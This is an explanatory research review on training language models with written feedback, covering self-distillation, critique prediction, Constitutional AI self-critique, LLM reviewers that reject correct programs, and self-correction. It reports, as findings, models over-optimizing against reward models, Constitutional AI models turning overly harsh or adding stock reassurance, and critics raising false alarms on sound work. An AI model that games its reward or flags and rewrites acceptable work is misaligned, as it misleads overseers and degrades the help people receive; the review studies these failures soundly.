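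The loss itself can also make a model worse, even when the self-teacher is better, as Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*. Their example is a choice between an excellent answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.5 and a bad one worth 0. The table adds invented numbers to their example.

| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average value |
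|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the comment | 2% | 88% | 10% | 0.46 |
| Model after reading the comment | 60% | 1% | 39% | 0.605 |

A small, idealized training step on SDPO's loss takes probability away from the mediocre answer, but 78% of it goes to the bad answer and only 22% to the excellent one, so the average value falls. The loss is sensitive mainly to how much more often the model gives the mediocre answer than the self-teacher would, and much less to where the probability should go instead.

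A model whose answers nearly all pass is in a similar position, because most of its probability is already on good enough answers. A comment that pushes it toward more ambitious answers, with mixed results, could make it worse in this way. Agrawal and colleagues propose a different loss, −Σ q log p, where q is the self-teacher's probability for a token and p is the model's. Under this loss, the same small step raises the average. Their method, DistIL, also outperformed SDPO in experiments on science, coding and math.

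### Checking whether the revision is better

SDPO doesn't check whether the feedback led to a better answer. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, add this check in a method they call RLTF-SD. The model writes several first attempts, a stronger model critiques each one, and the first model revises them. A grader then scores both versions. The advantage of revision i is

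A_i = R(y′_i) − mean( R(y_1), …, R(y_n) ),

where R is the score, the y's are the first attempts and y′_i is the revision. Training then makes the revision more or less likely as a response to the original request, with the critique removed. The aim is for the model to write the revised answer on its first try.

Comparing revisions with first attempts matters when the critiques are good enough for every revision to pass. If only a quarter of the first attempts passed, each revision has an advantage of +0.75 over their average. Comparing the revisions with each other would give each an advantage of zero, just as in GRPO.

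When every first attempt passes, their average score is 1, and a revision can't score higher. Its advantage is zero if it also passes and negative if it fails. In most of their experiments, Song and colleagues also ended the exchange as soon as an answer was right, so the model didn't revise it. With pass/fail grading, then, a model trained this way can't learn an improvement from a comment on passing work.

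Finer scores can distinguish between acceptable letters. If the first Deeks letters average 7 out of 10 and a revision gets 8, its advantage is +1. If the comment flagged a problem that wasn't there and the revision gets 6, the advantage is −1, and training makes that revision less likely. Fine-tuning on revisions would make it more likely. But the grader has to tell a good letter from a slightly better one, which is where scores were already weak.

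Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on critiques from Qwen3-235B, a far larger model. The table shows how well Llama did on its first attempt, without any critique. A related method, RLTF-FM, trains the model to predict the critique.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 (math) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
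| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing, out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

When GRPO rewarded both the first attempt and the revision, the model got better at using critiques, but its first-attempt accuracy on the logic puzzles was 35.2%, slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO.

The content of the critiques mattered too, at least on puzzles and math. RLTF-SD did worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the previous answer was correct. They did not run this comparison on stories, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement in stories came from the content of the critiques and how much came from training on second drafts that scored well.

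### Predicting the comment

RLTF-FM treats the critique as text for the model to learn. The model sees a request x and its own answer y, and trains to produce the critique c that the stronger model wrote. The loss is

−log π(c | x, y),

calculated over the tokens of the critique. Training adds this to ordinary reinforcement learning, with a weight that controls how much it counts.

Song and colleagues argue that predicting critiques can improve a model's answers because it requires the model to represent more about an answer than earning an occasional reward does. For a simplified model, they prove that critique prediction changes the internal representation in directions that rewards barely affect early in training. They don't prove that these changes improve answers, but critique prediction did improve answers in their experiments. RLTF-FM beat RLTF-SD on puzzles and math but not on writing.

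Of these methods, this one makes the most straightforward use of a comment on a passing answer. The model is trained to predict the comment's tokens, which provide a training signal whether or not the answer passed. To predict the comment about Deeks, the model would have to register that the manager mentioned his lateness, that the letter left it out, and that the new employer's hours might matter.

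However, the model could learn all this and still not ask the manager. The critique loss trains it to say what a reviewer would say, and any effect on the letter is indirect. Luo and colleagues tried critique fine-tuning, a similar method without reinforcement learning, on short comments from GPT-5-nano, and average math accuracy fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. Others have succeeded with the technique using detailed critiques, so the quality of the comments probably matters a great deal. In the RLTF experiments on puzzles and math, the critic's instructions were to look for mistakes, suggest improvements and finish with a verdict. The model would often learn little beyond the verdict from a critique of a correct solution.

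A model trained this way can also critique its own drafts without a reviewer. On puzzles and math, this improved its answers for a few rounds before the gains leveled off. If reviewers often invent faults in good answers, the model will learn to predict those faults too, and may then "fix" them in its own drafts.

### Teaching a reward model to comment

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) use a limited number of expert comments to train a reward model, which then grades everything else. They use a stronger AI model in place of a human expert.

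In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for a first experiment to test an AI alignment research proposal, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The experts had to describe strengths as well as weaknesses before giving a score out of 100. The story expert was also asked for specific lines that stood out as strong or weak.

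Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured how much of that gain they could get with fewer expert gradings, using reward models that started as copies of the models in training. In some experiments they only changed the reward model's prompt, for example by adding a rubric based on the expert's comments. In others they fine-tuned it to write the expert's full assessment and score, then collected new assessments every few hundred training steps as the stories or plans changed.

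| Reward model | Stories: share of gain | Research plans: share of gain |
|---|---|---|
| No expert comments | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric based on expert comments | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer gradings | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fewer comments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more comments | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

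Rubrics helped with stories but did no better than the unaided reward model on research plans. Fine-tuning worked well in both settings.

For stories, Ye and Benton also trained a reward model only on the expert's scores, with as many gradings as in the largest fine-tuning run. The writing model over-optimized against it within 200 steps of every update. The reward model trained on full comments was much more robust to this, with 800 steps between updates. In another comparison, using only the comments, without the expert's scores, worked as well as using both and recovered about 80% of the gain.

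The comparison between scores and comments also differed in whether the reward model reasoned before scoring, though. The score-only model produced a number directly, while the other wrote an assessment first, which may explain some of its advantage. Reasoning can't explain all of it, because the reward model without expert comments also reasoned before scoring, and Qwen3-8B over-optimized against it within a few hundred steps.

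Every story and plan in these experiments received comments on its strengths and weaknesses, however good it was, so the method would not have to change for acceptable outputs. Another result suggests that comments on better work are necessary. Ye and Benton trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B with each of the reward models from successive stages of the story experiment. The first reward model had learned only from comments on the untrained model's stories and couldn't recover the full gain, but the later ones, which had also learned from comments on improved stories, could.

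The reward model still gives the writing model only a number. A comment that Deeks's manager should have had a question might train the reward model to score such questions higher, but the writing model would have to find them by trial and error. The expert's scores were also noisy. When Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of four to five points. A single grading can't reliably separate two stories whose quality differs by two points, though the comments may still describe a real difference between them.

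### Correcting mistakes and improving good work

SDPO's coding results and RLTF's results on puzzles and math come mostly from failed attempts, where a comment can point to a mistake and an automatic check can confirm the repair. These results show that a model can use a comment to change specific parts of an answer, and that doing so can teach it more than a score. That ability should carry over to comments on a good letter, but the improvement will probably be smaller, because fixing a program that crashes gains much more than adding a sensible question to a letter that was already fine. Luo and colleagues trained on a mix of right and wrong answers, so their results are harder to classify, but they also measured success by correct solutions.

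The summaries, stories and research plans are closer to the Deeks letter because they have no single right answer and a commenter can suggest improvements to any of them. But the models started well short of excellent. Llama's stories averaged 4.20 out of 10 before training, and Qwen's improved by 39 points out of 100. A critic much stronger than the writer can easily find something to say about such work. A leading model may have no stronger critic, and its answers leave less to criticize.

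AI graders measured all the gains in stories and plans. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the same model wrote the expert comments and graded the final results, so a higher score means that the trained model had learned to produce work that this grader scores highly. Human readers might not have preferred the stories.

There is a little evidence about whether training with critiques improves kinds of writing the critiques didn't cover. Song and colleagues trained their model only on stories, then tested it on WritingBench, which includes other kinds of writing. RLTF-SD beat GRPO by 1.97 points on stories and 0.79 points on WritingBench. The two tests use different prompts and graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but some of the benefit did carry over.

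## What happens when a model critiques answers that were already fine?

When a developer has no stronger model to act as critic, the easiest substitute is to have the model criticize its own answers. Anthropic did this in 2022 to make harmful answers harmless. Researchers have since measured how often critics report faults in sound work, and what happens when a model acts on those criticisms.

### The loop in Constitutional AI

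In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to make a model harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it would assist with almost anything. They gave it a red-team prompt, a request designed to provoke harmful behavior. After it answered, they used a fixed instruction to have it identify specific ways in which its answer was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and a second to have it rewrite the answer without that content. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model then critiques its answer as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and revises it to advise against the hacking.

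The model can then critique its revision in the same way. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds on each of 182,831 red-team prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model. In each round they drew the instructions at random from 16 principles, many of them quite similar. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from every round, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The training examples left out the critiques, so this was training on revisions, as in the Reddit summary experiments.

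The second stage was reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each red-team prompt, and another model used one of the principles to choose the less harmful answer. These choices, along with human judgments of helpfulness, trained a reward model.

The first answers were usually harmful, so the experiment tested whether self-critique can make a bad answer acceptable. It was not designed to test critiques of good answers. But Bai and colleagues found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. The three later rounds therefore give some idea of what happens when a model critiques an acceptable answer, because by then the answer was often already roughly acceptable.

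### Later rounds

Bai and colleagues read the later revisions and found some better than the first, though the improvement was less obvious. A reward model trained on human judgments of harmlessness scored each round higher than the last, but the researchers warn that such scores are less reliable at the high end. A reward model trained on judgments of helpfulness scored each round lower. Part of that drop was intended, because being helpful to someone who wants to hack a neighbor's wifi means helping with the hacking. By the later rounds there was less harm left to remove, and the answers may have been losing content worth keeping.

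In one published example, repeated critiques made a good answer worse. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The model's first answer gives tips, and its first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks and assistance programs. In its second critique, the model calls this revision perfect, and it then hardly changes it. In the third, it criticizes the answer for not pointing out that theft is illegal, although the answer already did, and calls for stronger discouragement. It then adds a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nothing in the request suggests that the user is a child. The final answer no longer mentions the law and ends with a platitude about being ethical and respectful toward others.

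Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Small models' revisions were more harmless when the models wrote a critique first, but the critique made no noticeable difference for large models. In samples from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often "inaccurate or overstated". They kept the critiques anyway because critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it notice subtler harms.

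This result doesn't show that critiques are useless for good answers. The instruction to revise already specified the problem, and a large model can probably recognize burglary tips without writing a critique first. An instruction to improve the Deeks letter wouldn't specify what to improve, so a critique would add more, but it would also be more likely to be wrong.

The reinforcement learning stage caused a different problem. Models trained for too long became overly harsh, or the reward for harmlessness led them to add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers to red-team prompts. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, the model correctly said no, then told the user that they were valued exactly as they were and offered to listen.

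Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and they used a mixture of principles to choose between answers. When the judging model reasoned before choosing, it was usually almost 100% sure, and training on such labels produced more extreme answers. They limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which worked better. They judged most of these improvements by reading the answers, so it's hard to say how much each remedy helped.

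### Weaker critics and amplified errors

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, ran one round of critique and revision on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first suppressed the models' tendency to refuse, then gave them 90 harmful requests. Self-critique greatly reduced harm in the two models based on Llama. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to notice the harm, and some critiques suggested improvements to the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often noticed the harm but kept the harmful content and added a warning.

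After its refusals were suppressed, Qwen almost always answered "no" when asked directly whether a situation was wrong, yet it could still pick out harmful situations in a multiple-choice test, so the failures were not simply due to ignorance. Suppressing refusals had damaged Qwen and Gemma more than the Llama models, which may explain much of the difference between them. Still, a model can have the knowledge a good critique requires and not use it when writing one.

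Chacón Menke and Tan also found that the critic could flag harmless answers and change them unnecessarily. They prevented this by listing the kinds of harm to look for and by telling the critic to recommend a refusal only "if necessary". They don't report how often either version went wrong. The original method instructed the model to identify specific ways in which its answer was harmful, which assumes the answer was harmful.

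In *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), Xue Zhang used Constitutional AI to train Llama 3 8B. Attacks on the model succeeded 40.8% less often, but it became less helpful, and the final version showed clear signs of model collapse, in which training on generated text degrades a model. Zhang suspects that the small model's outputs were too poor to learn from.

The LessWrong post *model driven feedback could amplify alignment failures* argues that a model trained on its own outputs may get worse in whatever ways it was already bad. The post concedes that experiments had found more benefit than harm so far. It recommends a safer approach in which models write critiques to help people notice flaws, and people make the final judgment. A reply points out that Anthropic had apparently noticed the problem without worrying much, and quotes the passage about inaccurate critiques. That passage also notes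 that the revisions were still generally more harmless than the original answers.

That defense is reasonable when the original answer explains how to rob a shop, because nearly any rewrite that removes the instructions is an improvement, even if the critique was confused. It doesn't work for the Deeks letter, which was already good. The letter had no large fault to remove, so a rewrite based on a confused critique is more likely to make changes for their own sake.

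### Code reviewers that reject correct programs

Researchers can count false alarms only on work they know is sound. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used three coding benchmarks with more than 700 tasks, and had a correct program and a buggy one for each task. Five models read the task and one program, without running it, and decided whether the program met the requirement.

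Jin and Chen tried three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked the model to explain any rejection and fix the program. The table shows how often each model rejected a correct program on HumanEval, one of the benchmarks.

| Reviewer | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
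| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

Every model rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest. On MBPP, a larger benchmark, the longest prompt increased GPT-4o's false rejections from 184 to 451. GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs with the shortest prompt, and the longer prompts eliminated nearly all of these mistakes. It therefore rejected about 14 more correct programs for each buggy one it stopped accepting.

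This result is stranger because the models gave their verdicts before writing any explanation, as the prompts required. Perhaps a prompt that describes at length what to do about a fault makes the model more likely to report one.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by the main fault each claimed. In 48%, the model said the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would make it fail. Another 14% added a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13% claimed an error at a boundary, such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to", and 12% misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so the false alarms looked like serious criticism. A similar critique of the Deeks letter might insist that a reference must state why the employee left, or wrongly complain that the letter calls him a manager.

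Even when GPT-4o correctly rejected a HumanEval program, its explanation could be wrong. Its explanations described the symptoms accurately 98% of the time but identified the type of bug only 59% of the time. This matters if a developer wants to train on the explanation as well as the verdict.

These rates probably overstate the problem for current models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are old, and some of the benchmark tasks are loosely worded, so a reviewer might reject a program that fails one plausible reading of the task. Running tests also reduces false rejections. When a model rejected a program and offered a fix, Jin and Chen tested both versions and usually overruled the rejection if the original passed. This reduced the average rate of false rejections on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, but slightly increased the number of buggy programs accepted. The tests included the benchmark's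 own, which its correct programs were already known to pass, so the method would probably help less on new code.

OpenAI reports a similar benefit from a code reviewer it built for actual use. When a GPT-5 model could read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. A critic reviewing a reference letter can at least compare each complaint with what the manager wrote, though it has no code to run.

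### When the critic thinks someone wants rigor

A more recent experiment shows that strong models can be much better at leaving sound work alone, until something suggests they should be strict. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write notes to themselves and read them in later conversations. In one experiment, a user described a setback caused by uncritical feedback, such as failing an exam or having a flawed report approved without proper checks, and was frustrated at having been reassured instead of corrected. The model could save a note about this, and then evaluated different work in a new session with the note loaded.

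Liang and colleagues tested five Claude models on 40 sound arguments. Without notes, no model claimed to find flaws in more than 4% of them. With notes from the conversations about rigor, the figure was 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6 also raised far more false alarms with the notes, though fewer than the other four.

The notes also led all five models to give lower grades to fully correct olympiad proofs. In another test, each model compared two poems, with the better one presented as the user's. Opus 4.7 preferred the better poem 55% of the time without notes and 24% of the time with them.

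The user's request was reasonable, and the arguments were equally sound in both conditions. But about 92% of the notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, and the models applied it even where there was nothing to correct. A developer who tells a critic to be rigorous about answers that have already passed may get the same result. The sample of arguments was small, and another model decided whether each piece of feedback asserted a flaw, but the share that did rose from under 4% to around half, which is too large an increase for either limitation to explain easily.

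Asking for kindness caused the opposite mistake. After a user shared a painful event and asked for empathy, the notes led Sonnet 4.6 to miss errors in 29.3% of incorrect math solutions, up from 22.0%. A critic's instructions can therefore make it too harsh or too lenient, so a developer needs to test it on both sound and flawed work.

Critics can also misjudge difficult work without being asked to be severe. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system that writes proofs for open mathematical problems and has a critic check them. The critic helped keep out wrong solutions on almost every problem. However, it rejected one proof at every stage, though human referees judged that proof correct apart from minor revisions, and it accepted a proof of another problem that the referees rejected.

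### Why most complaints can be wrong

A critic's complaints are more often wrong when most of the answers it reviews are good. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 20 of them are flawed. If a critic flags 90% of the flawed answers and 10% of the other 980, it makes 18 correct complaints and 98 wrong ones, so about 84% of its complaints are wrong.

The next table keeps the same invented answers and changes only the share of good answers that the critic flags.

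| Good answers wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Complaints that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 10 | 35% |
| 4% | 18 | 39 | 69% |
| 10% | 18 | 98 | 84% |
| 60% | 18 | 588 | 97% |

The 4% row roughly matches the false-alarm rates of Claude models without the notes about rigor, and the 60% row roughly matches their rates with the notes. Most of the critic's complaints are right only if it flags fewer than about 1.8% of the good answers.

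A developer could easily miss this problem when choosing a critic. On a test with equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, only 10% of the original critic's complaints would be wrong, so the critic would look much more useful than it would be on a model that rarely fails.

Requiring two critics to agree would help if their mistakes were unrelated. At the original rates, they would agree on about 16 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 38% of their joint complaints would be wrong. But different models often make similar mistakes. The same four kinds of invented fault were the most common for all five of Jin and Chen's reviewers, so a second critic may confirm a false alarm instead of catching it.

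The calculation applies to critics that claim to have found a fault. A reviewer who calls the Deeks letter good and suggests asking about the new job's hours has not raised a false alarm. The suggestion could still be bad, and none of these experiments measured how often suggestions for improving good work are bad.

### Acting on a false alarm

A false alarm harms an answer only if the model acts on it. Early evidence was discouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers and try again, without telling them whether their first answers were right. After one round, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. GPT-4's accuracy on school math fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, then to 89.0% after a second round.

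Some earlier studies found that self-correction helped, but they used the known answers to decide when a model should stop, so it could never change an answer that was already correct. Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains came from giving the model clearer instructions when it revised than when it first answered. On one writing task, a first attempt with better instructions scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

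Newer models do better, at least on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a range of puzzles, exam questions and word games. Averaged over the models, self-correction improved performance on every benchmark. It worked best on logic problems where a model can easily check whether its answer satisfies the conditions. On these problems, no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro improved from 97% to 100% without changing any correct answers to wrong ones.

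On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 34.2% to 35.4%. It changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so it lost more than a quarter of the answers it had got right. Some of the right answers to such hard questions must have been lucky guesses, so this doesn't mean a model would abandon a quarter of the answers it had good reason to give.

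In the word game Codenames, as in writing a letter, many moves are acceptable. A player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had the chance to reconsider, it replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models' scores rose. Reconsidering an acceptable answer can therefore be useful, but a model that changes nearly all its answers isn't identifying which ones need changing.

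Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the overall effect. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, h is the share of right answers that revision spoils, and r is the share of wrong answers that it repairs, the change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a) · r − a · h.

Zhang tested 29 open models on reading comprehension, school math and causal reasoning, though not every model on every task. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. On reading comprehension, for example, Llama 3.1 70B started with 2,921 right answers and 349 wrong ones. It corrected 35% of the wrong answers (122) but changed 5.4% of the right ones (159) to wrong, so its accuracy fell.

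The formula shows why this gets harder as models improve. On the same task, Olmo 3.1 32B gained 1.7 percentage points because it spoiled only 1.4% of its right answers while repairing 20.7% of its wrong ones. If each model had kept the same rates but started with 98% of its answers right, Olmo would have lost about one point and Llama 4.6. To break even at that level, Llama would have to spoil no more than about 0.7% of its right answers. These rates probably change as a model improves, though, and Zhang did not test the leading commercial models.

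The wording of the request also matters. In a reading comprehension test, Zhang compared five instructions using the same first answers from 11 models. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least when the instruction told the model to keep its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it. In a small test reported in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 correct answers when asked only "Are you sure?" It rarely did so when a critique examined its reasoning without asserting that the answer was wrong.

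A model can also resist bad criticism. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad math problems, and it got 52 right. When the same model reviewed its solutions, it rejected 85% of the wrong ones and 18 of the 52 right ones. gpt-oss-20b, a reviewer from another model family, rejected only 56% of the wrong solutions and one of the right ones. After one revision, accuracy rose to 64% with gpt-oss-20b's reviews and to 58% with self-review, though the smaller gain could easily have been chance. About 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reports were unreadable and counted as approvals, which may have slightly reduced the number of correct solutions it was recorded as rejecting.

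In self-review, the model wrongly rejected 18 correct answers. It replaced three of them with wrong answers but kept the other 15, which limited the damage. Training the model to predict the same critiques could remove some of this protection, because the training data would include all 18 false rejections, even the 15 it had ignored.

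## What do annotators' written reasons add to their verdicts?

Developers already pay people to choose between answers, and for a little more they can ask them to write down why. Suppose an annotator compares two acceptable letters for Martin Deeks and prefers the one that gives the year he took over the month-end reports. That letter is also shorter. The choice alone fits "give dates" and "write less" equally well, so a model could learn either. An accurate sentence of explanation would settle which one the annotator meant.

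### What annotators write down

In 2007, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko had annotators highlight the passages of a film review that justified calling it positive or negative, and used the highlights to train a classifier. e-SNLI, which Camburu and colleagues released in 2018, contains explanations in people's own words of why one sentence does or doesn't follow from another. Rationale datasets for chatbots later applied the same approach to preference pairs. Each entry contains a prompt, two answers, a verdict and a reason for the verdict.

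A team at NVIDIA has released two such datasets. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people independently compared each pair of answers. They rated both answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better one, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained the choice. They could reject both answers, but the researchers didn't allow ties because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one 45.5% of the time.

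The instructions gave little guidance on how to write the reasons, which averaged four sentences, or about 100 words. Nearly 98% mention both answers. In 7.6% of cases, the annotator never stated which answer was better, and some of these annotators wrote that the two were equal, although the form had required them to choose. Wang and colleagues left these reasons out to keep the format uniform, but "they are equal" may be the most accurate reason anyone could give when comparing two good letters.

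*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons, including code, science and 13 languages, with stricter instructions. Annotators wrote one or two sentences, avoided vague statements, and began by restating the verdict in a fixed form. The average reason fell from 483 characters to 215, and the fixed opening takes up about 40 of those, which leaves room for perhaps one or two points about the answers.

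### What the reasons mention when both answers are good

The researchers counted how many reasons contain words linked to each quality, such as "accurate" for correctness or "clear" for coherence. They also had a language model classify the HelpSteer2 reasons. The table includes a second HelpSteer2 word count, published with HelpSteer3.

| Quality | HelpSteer2, first word count | HelpSteer2, second word count | HelpSteer2, classified by a model | HelpSteer3, word count |
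|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 12.9% | 67.7% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 66.5% | 30.3% | 49.5% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 46.5% | 23.6% | 31.2% |
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 39.2% | 77.5% | 16.5% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 9.2% |

Verbosity came slightly ahead of coherence in the first count, but this may have come from the way Wang and colleagues counted. The second count, with the same list of words, found coherence in two thirds of the reasons, and the model's classification also put coherence ahead of verbosity. Wang and colleagues were surprised by the first result and suggested that annotators had little to say about coherence because the answers already averaged 3.64 out of 4 for it, so both answers in a pair were probably coherent.

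Their explanation is still plausible in general, because people explaining a choice mention what differs between the options. If both Deeks letters are honest, no annotator will write that the winner is honest, though any of them would have rejected a letter that invented a qualification. A training set of thousands of these reasons would contain a lot about dates and phrasing and almost nothing about honesty. The counts therefore show which qualities vary between answers, and they can omit an essential quality if every answer has it.

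The instructions for HelpSteer2 strengthen this effect. Annotators were supposed to choose "slightly better" only when the answers followed the request equally well and were equally correct, so the reason for a slight preference almost had to be about clarity, format or taste. The guidelines give an example with two correct explanations of photosynthesis, in which the sample reason for preferring one is its style and formatting, along with the fact that it contains more facts. So when two answers are both good and close in quality, the reasons are likely to be mostly about presentation.

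Another reason the HelpSteer3 figure for verbosity is hard to interpret is that the word list includes both "concise" and "detailed". The figure shows that length or detail came up in almost a third of the reasons, but not whether annotators wanted more or less.

### Comments on one answer at a time

The HelpSteer3 project (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also collected comments that avoid this problem. They cover 81,642 individual answers, and each comment is 50 to 250 words long and begins with a statement of how helpful the answer is. Annotators saw both answers to a prompt, partly so that they wouldn't be too harsh about minor faults, but when commenting on one they were not allowed to mention the other. An annotator could therefore praise a letter's honesty even if the other letter was just as honest.

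A separate group of annotators then used these comments to edit 14,461 of the answers. They skipped answers that most annotators had rated "perfectly helpful", because the researchers thought these "cannot be meaningfully improved". They also skipped those that most had rated "not helpful", which would have needed a complete rewrite. The closest examples of improving acceptable work are therefore the edits to answers rated "mostly helpful", which the guidelines define as leaving some room for improvement.

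The researchers also removed any comment that began by calling the answer perfectly helpful, reasoning that it would contain no suggestion. If a reviewer called the Deeks letter perfectly helpful and then advised asking about the new job's hours, this filter would delete that advice.

For each answer, the researchers kept only the comments of the three annotators whose ratings agreed most. They noticed that when four annotators rated an answer perfectly helpful and one rated it only slightly helpful, the one was usually mistaken. This fits the evidence that most complaints about good work are false alarms. But sometimes the dissenting annotator has spotted a real problem, and the filter removes that comment too.

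Editors don't seem to have padded the answers. General answers grew by an average of 34 characters, or about 2%, and science answers became slightly shorter. Code answers grew by 782 characters, probably because editors added explanations and handled more cases.

#### What the comments and edits taught

Wang and colleagues used the data to train one model to write comments and another to edit answers based on those comments. They tested this system on Arena Hard, in which an AI judge scores answers to 500 difficult user requests. The system raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 74.8. The stronger Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B gained less, rising from 85.0 to 87.0.

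They also trained an editing model on the same edits without the comments. The next table compares the two models on Nemotron's answers, after supervised fine-tuning only. AlpacaEval consists of much simpler requests.

| Nemotron's answers | AlpacaEval (simple) | Arena Hard (difficult) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Edited without comments | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Edited with comments | 64.4 | 86.4 |

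On simple requests, editing helped more without comments. On difficult requests, editing improved the answers only with comments, though the margins of error overlap. A general habit of polishing seems to be enough for easy requests, while harder ones seem to need someone to find the weakness in the answer.

Fine-tuning on human revisions also had a drawback. The editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments identified clear improvements. Human editors had kept most of each original, so the model could get most tokens right by copying it. Reinforcement learning fixed this by rewarding good edits more than unchanged answers or edits that ignored the comments.

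The commenting model had learned to describe answers, often without suggesting improvements. Only about two of the ten comments it wrote on each answer contained usable criticism. Generating up to 64 comments and favoring those with words such as "however" and "lack" raised Nemotron's Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned models on the edited answers so that they would write better answers without any comments. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard, but its training examples began as drafts by the stronger Nemotron. Nemotron's rise from 85.0 to 88.4 is a fairer measure of the comments' effect, though it can't all be due to them, because a reward model had also picked the best of several edited answers for each prompt.

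### Training on the reasons

Comments on single answers clearly can help. Wang and colleagues tested whether the reasons for a choice between two answers teach more than the choice alone. They trained three versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to compare answers. The first learned to give only the verdict, and the second learned to write an annotator's full reason before the verdict. The third learned to write only the sentence that stated the verdict, which included a "because" about half the time. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how well models recognize the better of two answers.

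| What the model learned to write | Overall | Good versus great answers | Math and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 90.0% | 80.0% | 90.9% |
| Sentence stating the verdict | 88.4% | 78.7% | 85.3% |
| Full reason, then verdict | 88.1% | 82.2% | 84.9% |

Overall, the reasons made the model worse. The researchers suggest that a model learns more by inferring why people prefer an answer than by training on their explanations. However, most of the loss was in math and code, which the training data barely covered. On good versus great answers, the category closest to comparing acceptable outputs, full reasons did best by 2.2 points. A lead of that size in one category is weak evidence that reasons help with such comparisons.

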